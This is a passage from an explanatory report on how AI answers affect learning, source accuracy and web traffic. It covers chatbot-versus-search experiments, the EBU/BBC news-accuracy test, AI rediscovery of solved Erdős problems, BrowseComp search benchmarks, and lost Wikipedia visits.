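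The two studies disagree most sharply on how much people felt they had learned, because both teams asked about it. Melumad and Yun's participants reported learning less from AI summaries, while Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's rated the two tools about the same. The topics may partly explain the difference. Most adults have heard the arguments for and against school uniforms, so they could learn little from either tool, whereas someone who has never grown vegetables has much more to learn. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen acknowledge that familiar topics may have limited the gains they could measure. Their sample was also unusual, since about two thirds of participants lived in South Africa and 87% had at least a bachelor's degree.

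The times in the last row of the table may matter even more. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users spent less time learning than their search users, and that lower effort is central to their explanation. In the later study, the chatbot users spent almost 50% longer than the search users. The search users averaged 4.23 queries and clicks combined. They typed fewer queries than the chatbot users typed prompts (an average of 3.11), so they clicked between one and three results each on average. They therefore did little of the patient comparison of sources that is supposed to make search better for learning. If more effort leads to deeper learning, there was no reason to expect the search group to do better.

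The later study therefore doesn't refute Melumad and Yun's explanation, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that a chatbot makes learning shallow however people use it. People who spent eight minutes asking a chatbot about vegetarianism did as well as people who spent five and a half minutes with a search engine. Both teams tested people immediately, so it is unknown whether the chatbot users would still have done as well a month later.

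### Students who had to check their sources

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, compared using an AI tool and ordinary web search together with using either alone. They randomly assigned 96 students at a Chinese vocational college to these three conditions, with 32 in each. They told all the students to verify what they found and used an eye tracker to record where on the screen the students looked.

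Students with only the AI tool finished fastest, found the work least demanding and trusted their tool most. They also looked less at evidence about sources, made fewer attempts to cross-check sources and revised their answers less often. Students with both tools spent 27.9% of their viewing time on source evidence, the largest share of any group, and did best on a follow-up task that resembled the first.

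Some of this follows from the design, because students who have only a chatbot have less to check its answer against and will naturally look at fewer sources. A more informative result is that students who spent a larger share of their time on source evidence scored higher on the follow-up task, even after the researchers adjusted for which tools they had. A one standard deviation increase in that share went with a 0.28 standard deviation increase in the score. But the researchers did not assign students to spend longer on sources, and better students may both check more and score higher.

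Comparing this experiment with the results for the chatbot with links suggests that instructions matter a good deal. About three quarters of the people who used that chatbot never opened a source when nobody required them to check. If a teacher or an employer does require it, a chatbot and a search engine together may work better than either alone. Ma and colleagues caution that their results don't show whether students would make the effort unprompted.

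### Why education research looks more favorable

Research on schools reports much more positive results than these experiments. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes four meta-analyses from 2025, each combining the results of many studies. In all four, the use of language models was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, and with smaller gains in motivation and reasoning. Voinea and colleagues add that most of the interventions lasted only weeks and had no follow-up test.

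These studies mostly test whether an AI tutor improves a lesson, which is a different question from Melumad and Yun's. A school can program the tutor to ask questions, give hints and hold back the answer, so that the student has to do some of the work. A person who asks a chatbot how to plant a garden usually just gets the answer. AI tutoring can therefore improve learning even if AI summaries weaken it.

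The size of the gains is also in doubt. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues combined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals publish favorable results more readily than disappointing ones. After they corrected for it, the average gain fell by about two-thirds, to 0.196 standard deviations. That would move a student in the middle of a class of 100 up about eight places. The effects also varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find a large benefit or serious harm.

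A narrower review of randomized trials, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, estimates that personalized language-model study aids raised theoretical knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations across 12 trials with 955 students. Its plots showed no sign of publication bias, but results varied widely between trials, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

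Access to a tutor doesn't guarantee that students will learn from it, either. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews several controlled studies in which well-structured AI tutoring improved learning. It also reports that Ruffle&Riley, a conversational tutor, engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning, and that users of Khanmigo, another AI tutor, often had little real tutoring conversation with it even after long-term access. The review finds far more evidence of good short-term performance than of durable learning that carries over to new problems.

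### Whether people lose the ability to search

Someone who learns very little about gardening from a chatbot could still search as well as before, because searching is a separate skill. It includes thinking of a useful query, guessing from a two-line preview which page is worth opening, and noticing when a page is out of date or meant to sell something.

No one in these studies had to find something new after losing access to the AI. Ma and colleagues let students keep their assigned tools for the follow-up task, and say that the results don't measure long-term ability. Marois (2026), in *Learning and engaging with AI*, recorded the search strategies of 60 people as they answered essay questions with the web or a chatbot, but the surprise test afterward was about the content of the essays. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, people who wrote essays with a chatbot were worse than the other participants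 at quoting what they had written minutes before. They may have failed to remember the text only because they hadn't composed it.

The closest evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which hiding AI Overviews still raised clicks after the two groups swapped conditions. A few weeks with overviews therefore do not seem to stop people from opening links once the overviews are gone, although opening links is easier than the rest of searching.

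Research on calculators offers some reassurance. Voinea and colleagues report that students who practiced with calculators and then took tests without them gained little, but were no worse off than other students. They also argue that the comparison with AI has limits. A calculator does the arithmetic, but the student still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. An AI system can do all of this. In search, it can word the queries, choose the pages and combine what they contain, so the user may get no practice at any of these steps.

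A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to search with or without AI answers for six months, then give everyone plain links and a set of unfamiliar questions, including some for which the top result is wrong. Teenagers would need a separate study because they may never have learned to search without AI.

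## Tests of what AI answers say and which sources they cite

The experiments on clicks and learning do not establish how often AI answers are right. Accuracy matters more as people open fewer sources, because someone who reads only the answer is left with any mistakes in it.

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized the test with the BBC. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind.

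There doesn't seem to have been another round since. When it published the results, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still quoting the same figures in July 2026, and by then 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news.

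### How the journalists scored the answers

Every broadcaster used the same 30 questions from real audiences, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. The journalists judged whether each answer's facts and quotations were accurate, whether its sources supported its claims, and whether it separated opinion from fact. They also looked for missing context and for opinions that a reader might wrongly attribute to the broadcaster. On each point they recorded no problem, some problem or a significant problem. They scored 2,709 answers in all.

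| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's facts were about as reliable as the other assistants'. Across all four, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, with each assistant between 18% and 22%. Gemini did so badly because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% credited a source incorrectly or in a way nobody could check. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant problem falls to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing problem to about 18%.

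The EBU and BBC suspect that asking Gemini to use a particular broadcaster's reporting led it to name the broadcaster without providing a link. Most people don't make such a request, so Gemini's sourcing may be better in ordinary use.

The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. When asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions the broadcasters had added.

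The journalists who judged the answers worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for audiences and were pressing regulators to act, so they may have been strict. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences between languages and in how harshly people marked may explain some of that gap. The journalists didn't score ordinary search results or their own articles on the same scale, so the test can't show whether an AI answer is worse than what a person would otherwise have read.

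### How a good source drops out

A system with retrieval converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for stored documents with similar lists, as Friedmann explains in *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026). It then filters out the less relevant material before the language model writes the answer. A good page can drop out at any of these steps, and readers usually can't tell which one because they see only the finished answer and its links.

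An AI system may fail to retrieve a relevant page. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity answered that RTP had no information on the subject, although RTP had published articles about it. A system can also be correct that a source has no coverage, but draw an unsupported conclusion from that. Perplexity found no coverage of Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on the website of GPB, the Georgian broadcaster, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not made one.

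The system may also retrieve a page and then not use it. Perplexity gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK 19 links with an answer about the Myanmar earthquake, but the answer referred to only three of them. Leaving a page out is often right. For example, Perplexity's links for a question about the "Gulf of America" included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. But sometimes an answer leaves out an essential part of a page, as when Copilot cited a Czech article about a radio debate between two opposing views and mentioned only one of the views.

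An answer can use information without citing where it came from. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed account of China's exports, but many of the figures were in neither of the sources it cited. SRF found them nearly impossible to check. They might have come from another page or from the model's training, or ChatGPT might have invented them. When asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited the Canadian broadcaster CBC News, but its five links went to NPR, PBS, Britannica and two other websites.

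An answer can also cite a real page for a claim that the page does not support. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, call these "ceremonial citations". They are harder to notice than a missing link because the answer looks as if somebody has checked it.

Errors in AI answers can be small. When VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. A reader would conclude that climate change made about 11% of the events worse.

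The cited source contains both numbers, but ChatGPT left out the number of disasters studied. World Weather Attribution, a research group, recorded 219 disasters and had enough information to investigate only 29 of them in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. By leaving out the 29, ChatGPT turned a finding about most of the disasters studied into one about a small minority of those recorded. A reader who searched the linked page for "219" and "25" would find both and might think the answer was right unless she read the whole passage.

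### Three Google products, three sets of sources

News is only a small part of what people look up. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader set of 11,500 queries to compare the sources in Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight chatbot model. Of these queries, 5,000 were representative real searches. The rest included product searches, debate questions, requests for explanations from Reddit and searches for local services. When the researchers ran the queries on December 7 and 8, 2025, Google showed an AI Overview for 51.5% of the real searches.

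The overlap score for two lists of sources is the number of sources that appear in both, divided by the number of different sources in the two lists combined. A score of 1 means the lists contain the same sources, and 0 means they have none in common. For the 7,439 queries on which all three products gave sources, ordinary results and overviews scored an average of 0.18. Each list had about nine links, so roughly three were the same. Overviews and Gemini scored only 0.11, or about two links in common, although Google uses similar models for both.

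Two lists can overlap little and both still be good. The researchers also measured rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 too but gives more weight to the top of the list. On this measure, Google's ordinary results and its overviews scored 0.23, while Google and Bing scored 0.14 on a sample of 100 queries. So people who switched from Google to Bing would already have seen mostly different pages.

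The overviews and Gemini relied less on popular websites than ordinary results did, especially for the first source. That source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary results, 40.0% in overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Across all listed sources, the gap between ordinary results and overviews was only 1.3 percentage points. Both AI products also cited government and educational sites less often and YouTube more often. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC and *Nature*, that ask Google not to use their pages for it.

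Small websites therefore gain some visibility, and a person may learn about a specialist site that ordinary search ranks too low to notice. The site may still get few visitors, because people rarely click the links in AI answers.

Grossman and colleagues also tested how stable the sources were. They ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, so changes to the web could not explain any difference. They then made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as writing "what's" for "what is" or adding a question mark. The table gives the average rank-biased overlap between the two lists of sources:

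| | Ordinary results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same query, run twice | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Query with a trivial edit | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Gemini's sources varied so much between identical queries that rewording a query hardly increased the variation. The sources in AI Overviews were more stable when a query was repeated exactly, but changed more when it was reworded. When the sources changed more, the text of the answer tended to change more too. This makes an AI answer harder to return to than a list of links.

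The researchers searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" on the day of the boxing match, before it had taken place, and Google's overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account reported that he had won. Google may be aware of the risk, since only 8.1% of searches on trending topics produced an overview.

### AI-written pages among the sources

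In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) of Northwestern University put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them, and ran each text through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote it. Pangram classed 3,056 of these pages, or 16%, as AI-generated. McKay and Spina (2026) give a matching figure in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, where they write that around one in six sources used by AI search tools is an AI-generated website, but they don't name the study it comes from.

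The result counts individual pages rather than whole websites, and it covers pages the tools cited, which are not necessarily the pages they used. Each page counts once, however many answers cited it. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that an AI-written page can be accurate. They studied only AI tools, so we can't tell from their figure whether ordinary search results contain fewer AI-written pages.

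The researchers consider 16% a minimum. In their checks, Pangram did not mistake any of 200 human-written texts for AI, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%, though nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105 articles. The researchers could not read 27% of the cited pages. Some of these were PDFs, a common format for official reports and scientific papers, so the share among all the cited sources could be lower.

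Pangram classed 27.8% of Copilot's sources as AI-generated, compared with 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. The 25 websites that the tools cited most often, led by Wikipedia, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Nearly all the other AI-generated pages came from rarely cited websites, which readers are less likely to recognize.

This makes checking harder even for a careful person. Suppose she doubts an AI answer, opens the link beside it and finds the same claim there. If AI also wrote that page, the match is weak evidence that the claim is true, because both texts may repeat the same mistake. She would need to know who wrote the page and what they based it on, which she can't learn from a page without a named author or references.

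### Newer models, and the faults of ordinary search

AI answers have improved. The BBC ran a smaller test in December 2024, and EBU and BBC compared its results with the BBC's part of the 2025 test. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The real improvement may have been larger, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first test and free versions in the second. The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with samples of 362 and 237 answers, that drop could be due to chance.

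More recent figures come from *Introducing NewsBench*, which Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published before the 2026 US midterm elections. The company tested four chatbots on 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, health and other subjects. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

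These figures include small errors, such as a stock price that was off by a few dollars, so they don't show that AI answers have become less accurate since the EBU's test. ChatGPT's figures suggest that its answers have become more accurate. About a fifth of them had significant accuracy problems in the EBU's 2025 test, and fewer than a tenth had any factual error in Forum AI's. But the two tests used different questions and judges. Forum AI scored the answers with AI systems, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time. Some of their verdicts must therefore be wrong, and a few wrong verdicts can greatly change a rate as low as 9%.

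The same test shows that good sources don't guarantee a correct answer. Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. In one answer, Claude attributed two quotations to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, although NPR had correctly attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found more mixed results when it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its paper, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions. The chatbots answered many of them accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. People who relied on such answers could be wrong about what they were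 entitled to.

Ordinary search results mislead people as well. Grossman and colleagues searched for what members of the US Congress and their defeated opponents were known for, then looked up the sources in a database that rates the credibility of news outlets. The database had ratings for only about half of the sources. Among those with ratings, 10.6% of the sources in ordinary results were rated questionable, compared with 11.4% in overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. People who ask chatbots about politics may also learn as much as people who search the internet themselves, which is the main finding of *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025).

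A bigger difference appeared on contested questions. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 of these, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. About a third of the overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of these gave the other side further down, where a reader who wanted only a quick answer might never see it.

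## AI that finds what people had missed: the Erdős problems and a test of hard searches

A person could have answered most of the questions in those tests with an ordinary search. The best evidence that AI widens access to information comes from questions whose answers people had looked for and not found. In October 2025 two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that a specialist website listed as open.

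The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began compiling a list of them in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones others had already solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). His website gives each problem a page with a status, such as "open" or "solved", and space for comments. At the end of October 2025, the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

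An Erdős problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. In practice, the label means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find it, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies that includes Sawhney and Sellke's. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on one of Erdős's problems before he discovered that somebody had solved it decades earlier, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

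### How the searches worked

For every problem listed as open, Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot. They told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, whatever the website said about the problem's status, and gave it no hints about the mathematics. They ran some searches in ChatGPT and automated others, with GPT-5 also filtering the responses. The problem numbers could not have helped the search, because Bloom had assigned them long after the papers came out.

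GPT-5 located solutions to ten Erdős problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke found its references generally accurate and easy to verify, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. OpenAI employed Sellke and several of his coauthors, so they had an interest in a good result, but anyone with the training can check the ten papers.

Only about one search in 70 succeeded. Few people would run 700 searches by hand for ten finds, but automation makes the attempt worthwhile. In some of these cases, GPT-5 may have succeeded mainly because nobody had looked very hard.

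### Why mathematicians had missed the papers

Erdős and a coauthor posed Problem 339, about sets of whole numbers whose sums cover every large number, in a 100-page paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, and a person looking for a solution would have had to work out which of them dealt with Problem 339. GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that reasons for longer, found the existing solution on the first attempt from a screenshot. That success prompted the wider search.

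Problem 515 had been solved, but in different vocabulary. Erdős asked about "entire functions", while a 1984 paper proved a more general result about "subharmonic functions" without mentioning Erdős or his problem. Someone searching for the question's wording would probably not have found the paper. A 256-page survey did make the connection on page 27.

Problem 1043 is whether every flat shape defined by a certain kind of equation has some direction in which its shadow is at most 2 units long. In 1961, the mathematician Christian Pommerenke showed that some do not, by giving a shape whose shadow is longer than 2.386 units in every direction. But the result appeared in a brief remark between two theorems, and even the review of his paper in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature, does not mention it. Most of the work behind the remark was in an earlier paper he wrote in German.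 GPT-5 translated and explained that paper so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify the argument.

Mathematicians usually look for literature by following chains of references or guessing the right search phrase. With GPT-5, they can start from the mathematical statement, and it can also suggest literature that nobody knew to look for. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, gave GPT-5 a new theorem and asked for similar results in other fields. After eight minutes, it suggested a paper from 2000 on optimization with several competing goals. The paper looked so unrelated that he could have mistaken the suggestion for an error, but its proof contained a closely related result. He and his coauthors extended their theorem because of it.

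### The false announcement

Sellke's post accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post.

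The true result is better evidence about access to information than the false one would have been, because a model that devises a new proof hasn't recovered anything that people had lost.

### What has happened to the list since

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini to go through 700 problems marked open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. GPT-5 had presumably searched for solutions to most of the same problems three months earlier, so it seems to have missed some.

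It probably also missed the answer to Problem 333. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had got from the newer GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time an AI had solved an Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that this was his second such mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

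Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others now record on the site when AI systems have looked for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. Such records are useful, but Problem 333 shows that they can be unreliable.

An AI system can also produce a known result without giving its source. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. It first gave several wrong arguments, one of which relied on an online forum answer that did not exist, and then an elegant, correct proof. They were excited and nearly took the proof for a discovery, until they learned that Noga Alon, of Princeton, had made the same proof public nearly three years before. When they asked again in a new conversation, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

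AI systems have also begun to solve open Erdős problems themselves, as Weil wrongly announced they had. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 claim about points on a plane. By August the website listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, including many that Bloom had added since the previous autumn. The remaining problems are often hard. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even when a solution is correct, it can be hard to judge how much of it was already in the literature.

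### BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find

The ten rediscovered papers are a striking example, but they all come from one field, and the people searching knew how to use the results. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests search more systematically, with 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the question writers started with an answer (a person, place or thing) and then chose several facts that together fit nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father had spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Someone who already has the title can check it by looking up the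 cast, but finding it might mean going through dozens of series.

BrowseComp's question writers made sure that another person couldn't answer each question within ten minutes, and that neither ChatGPT nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web in many steps, could answer it. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later study, people who had to keep trying for at least two hours before giving up solved only 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted.

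When BrowseComp was new, most of the AI systems that OpenAI tested got less than 10% of the questions right. The best, which used specialized methods and a great deal of computing, got about half. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, Steel.dev, which sells browser software for AI agents and compiles company-reported scores, listed a few slightly higher results, up to 93.3% for a group of Claude agents working together. It also listed 84.0% for AREX-2, a fairly small model that anyone can download, so high scores no longer require the largest models.

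Ordinary users may not get the same performance, because companies let models read and write a lot of text in these tests. Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 use up to 10 million tokens, or fragments of text. The search tool also matters. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, compared four search services, allowing between one and 25 rounds of searching. Its best result, 89.0%, came from Claude Opus 5 with 25 rounds.

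### Searching or remembering

A high BrowseComp score doesn't prove that a system found the answers by searching. BrowseComp's questions have been public since 2025, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoBrowseComp* that some answers have leaked onto the web. A model may also know enough about 1990s television to guess the series and then look up the cast.

*LiveBrowseComp* tested this by taking away the search tools. One model still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers also removed every document that supported the right answer from a fixed library and let six models search it. The models averaged 6.2% with this library, compared with 26.1% without search. Fruitless searching seems to have made them miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. When good sources disappear, a person who relies on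 such a system could therefore be worse off than if it had not searched.

Several teams have written new questions that models are less likely to answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before its construction. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to generate 800 questions in English and Chinese whose answers depend on information from 2026. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) uses questions about Korea, and its researchers gave a sample of 60 to four native Korean speakers, who could use any search engine for half an hour per question. They gave no answer to 44 of the 60. The table shows the share of questions that people and AI systems got right:

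| Questions | Time people had for each | People | AI system with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, as tested in *LiveBrowseComp* | At least 2 hours before giving up | 30% | 72% (GPT-5.4) |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | At least 2 hours before giving up | 31% | 43% (GPT-5.4) |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 2 hours | 22% | 46% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| *K-BrowseComp* sample | 30 minutes | At most 27% | 43% (GPT-5.5) |

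People did about equally well on BrowseComp and *LiveBrowseComp*, so answers to the new questions don't seem harder to find. GPT-5.4 scored 29 percentage points lower on *LiveBrowseComp*, which suggests that much of its lead on BrowseComp came from what it already knew. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% of Wang and colleagues' questions correctly.

The AI systems were still ahead on all the new questions, and these figures may understate their ability. About one in eight of Wang and colleagues' questions failed a human check of their evidence or wording, and half of the Korean sample came from a set designed to make models fail. All the models in the table are also older than GPT-6 Astra. AI systems now probably find obscure facts more often than a person who spends an afternoon with a search engine.

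### What a better finder does for the person using it

The people and AI systems in these tests worked without each other's help. The scores therefore measure what a system can find, not whether someone who uses one could find the same thing alone. A pharmacist with an AI system may find a forgotten drug study in a minute but be no better at searching when the system is down. Research on learning hasn't settled whether she would get worse.

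An AI search can keep helping people after it ends if someone publishes the result. Anyone who visits Bloom's page for Problem 1043 can now learn of Pommerenke's remark without using AI. If Sawhney had kept the reference in a private chat, the next mathematician would have had to repeat the search.

Correct results can also be hard to recognize. BrowseComp uses questions with answers that are easy to check, but many real questions aren't like that. To accept the solution to Problem 515, Sawhney and Sellke had to read the 1984 paper closely and confirm that its definition of a subharmonic function covered Erdős's case. GPT-5 pointed them to the relevant passages, but they needed mathematical training to judge them. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from AI, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who will. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that other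 people post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked but no human has read.

The people who gain most may be those least able to find things themselves. Before OpenAI's result in May 2026, most of the new AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, which surprised Bloom. AI may also help people who can't read the language a source is written in. Pommerenke's German paper was of little use to readers who knew no German until GPT-5 translated it. *K-BrowseComp* suggests that AI can beat native speakers at searching in their own language, and someone who reads no Korean would presumably gain even more. But that person would have to trust a translation to check the answer against its source.

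Experts also benefit when they step outside their own specialty. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who contributed to Bubeck and colleagues' collection, asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions had a property he needed. In 22 seconds it gave him a proof that relied on a lemma he had never heard of. He looked up the lemma, confirmed it was real, and estimated that he had saved one to three hours. Later in the same project, GPT-5 Pro cited a paper that didn't exist. When he complained, it gave him a highly relevant paper but named the wrong authors. He could tell it was the right paper because he knew what result he was looking for.

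## Wikipedia and Stack Overflow when fewer people visit

GPT-5 could find forgotten solutions to Erdős's problems only because mathematicians had published them. Everyday AI answers also depend on published work, much of it by volunteers. Wikipedia, which volunteers write and correct, is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often. If AI answers keep readers away from Wikipedia, fewer people may start contributing to it.

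### The same article in English, German and French

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, of the University of Washington, estimated how many visits Wikipedia has lost because of Google's AI Overviews. Unlike Agarwal and Sen, they could not hide overviews from randomly chosen people, so they used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group.

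Suppose search engines send 1,000 visitors a month to the English article on volcanoes before overviews arrive and 850 afterward. The German article, whose readers don't see overviews, drops from 200 to 180, a loss of 10%, perhaps because a famous eruption is no longer in the news. If the English article had also lost 10%, it would have 900 visitors. It has 850, so the estimated effect of overviews is a loss of 50 out of 900, or 5.6%, compared with the 15% that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

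Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search visits to about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German, and about 531,000 that exist in both English and French. Their data run from December 2023 to December 2024. Google made AI overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, and did not begin introducing them in EU countries until after the data end. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. The researchers calculate that this comes to about 100 million lost visits a month.

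These figures come from the paper's October 27, 2026 version. The April 21 version gave a much larger loss, about 15%. It counted all page views instead of visits from search engines, and it compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It also compared the number of views lost instead of the percentage, and English articles have far more views to lose. If every edition lost a tenth of its readers, an average English article in that sample would lose 146 views a day and a Portuguese one only 10, and the method would count the difference as an effect of overviews. Total views actually fell by about 17% in English and about 14% in the other four languages combined. Comparing those percentages gives a loss of less than 4%, so the two versions conflict less than they seem to.

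### What could bias the estimate

The researchers knew which language people read in but not which country they were in. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, which until August 2024 was the only country where Google offered overviews to all users. Many of the English visits in the study therefore came from people who couldn't have seen an overview, and the loss among those who could was probably larger than 5%. That is one reason the estimate is so far below Agarwal and Sen's 38%, which applies only to searches where an overview appeared.

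The method also assumes that, without overviews, English visits would have risen and fallen in step with German and French ones. Before May 2024 they did so only roughly. The researchers calculated that the loss would still be distinguishable from zero if, for other reasons, English visits had drifted from German ones each month by up to 40% of the largest monthly drift seen before the launch, or from French ones by up to 35%. They consider the result quite robust, since the test lets these drifts build up over eight months. It still leaves some room for another explanation, such as a change in what English speakers were looking up.

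The size of the estimate depends a lot on the comparison language. English search visits fell by 16.5% relative to Japanese, using data only up to July 2024, which is three times the fall relative to German or French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this as support for the direction of the effect but not its size, because the Japanese edition has a very different audience. That seems right, but it means there is stronger evidence that visits fell than that they fell by 5%.

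Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Referrals probably understate the loss in one respect, because the study counts only the first page that people open when they arrive from a search engine. Those people often follow links to other articles, and such links account for roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic.

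### Wikipedia's own count, and the bots in it

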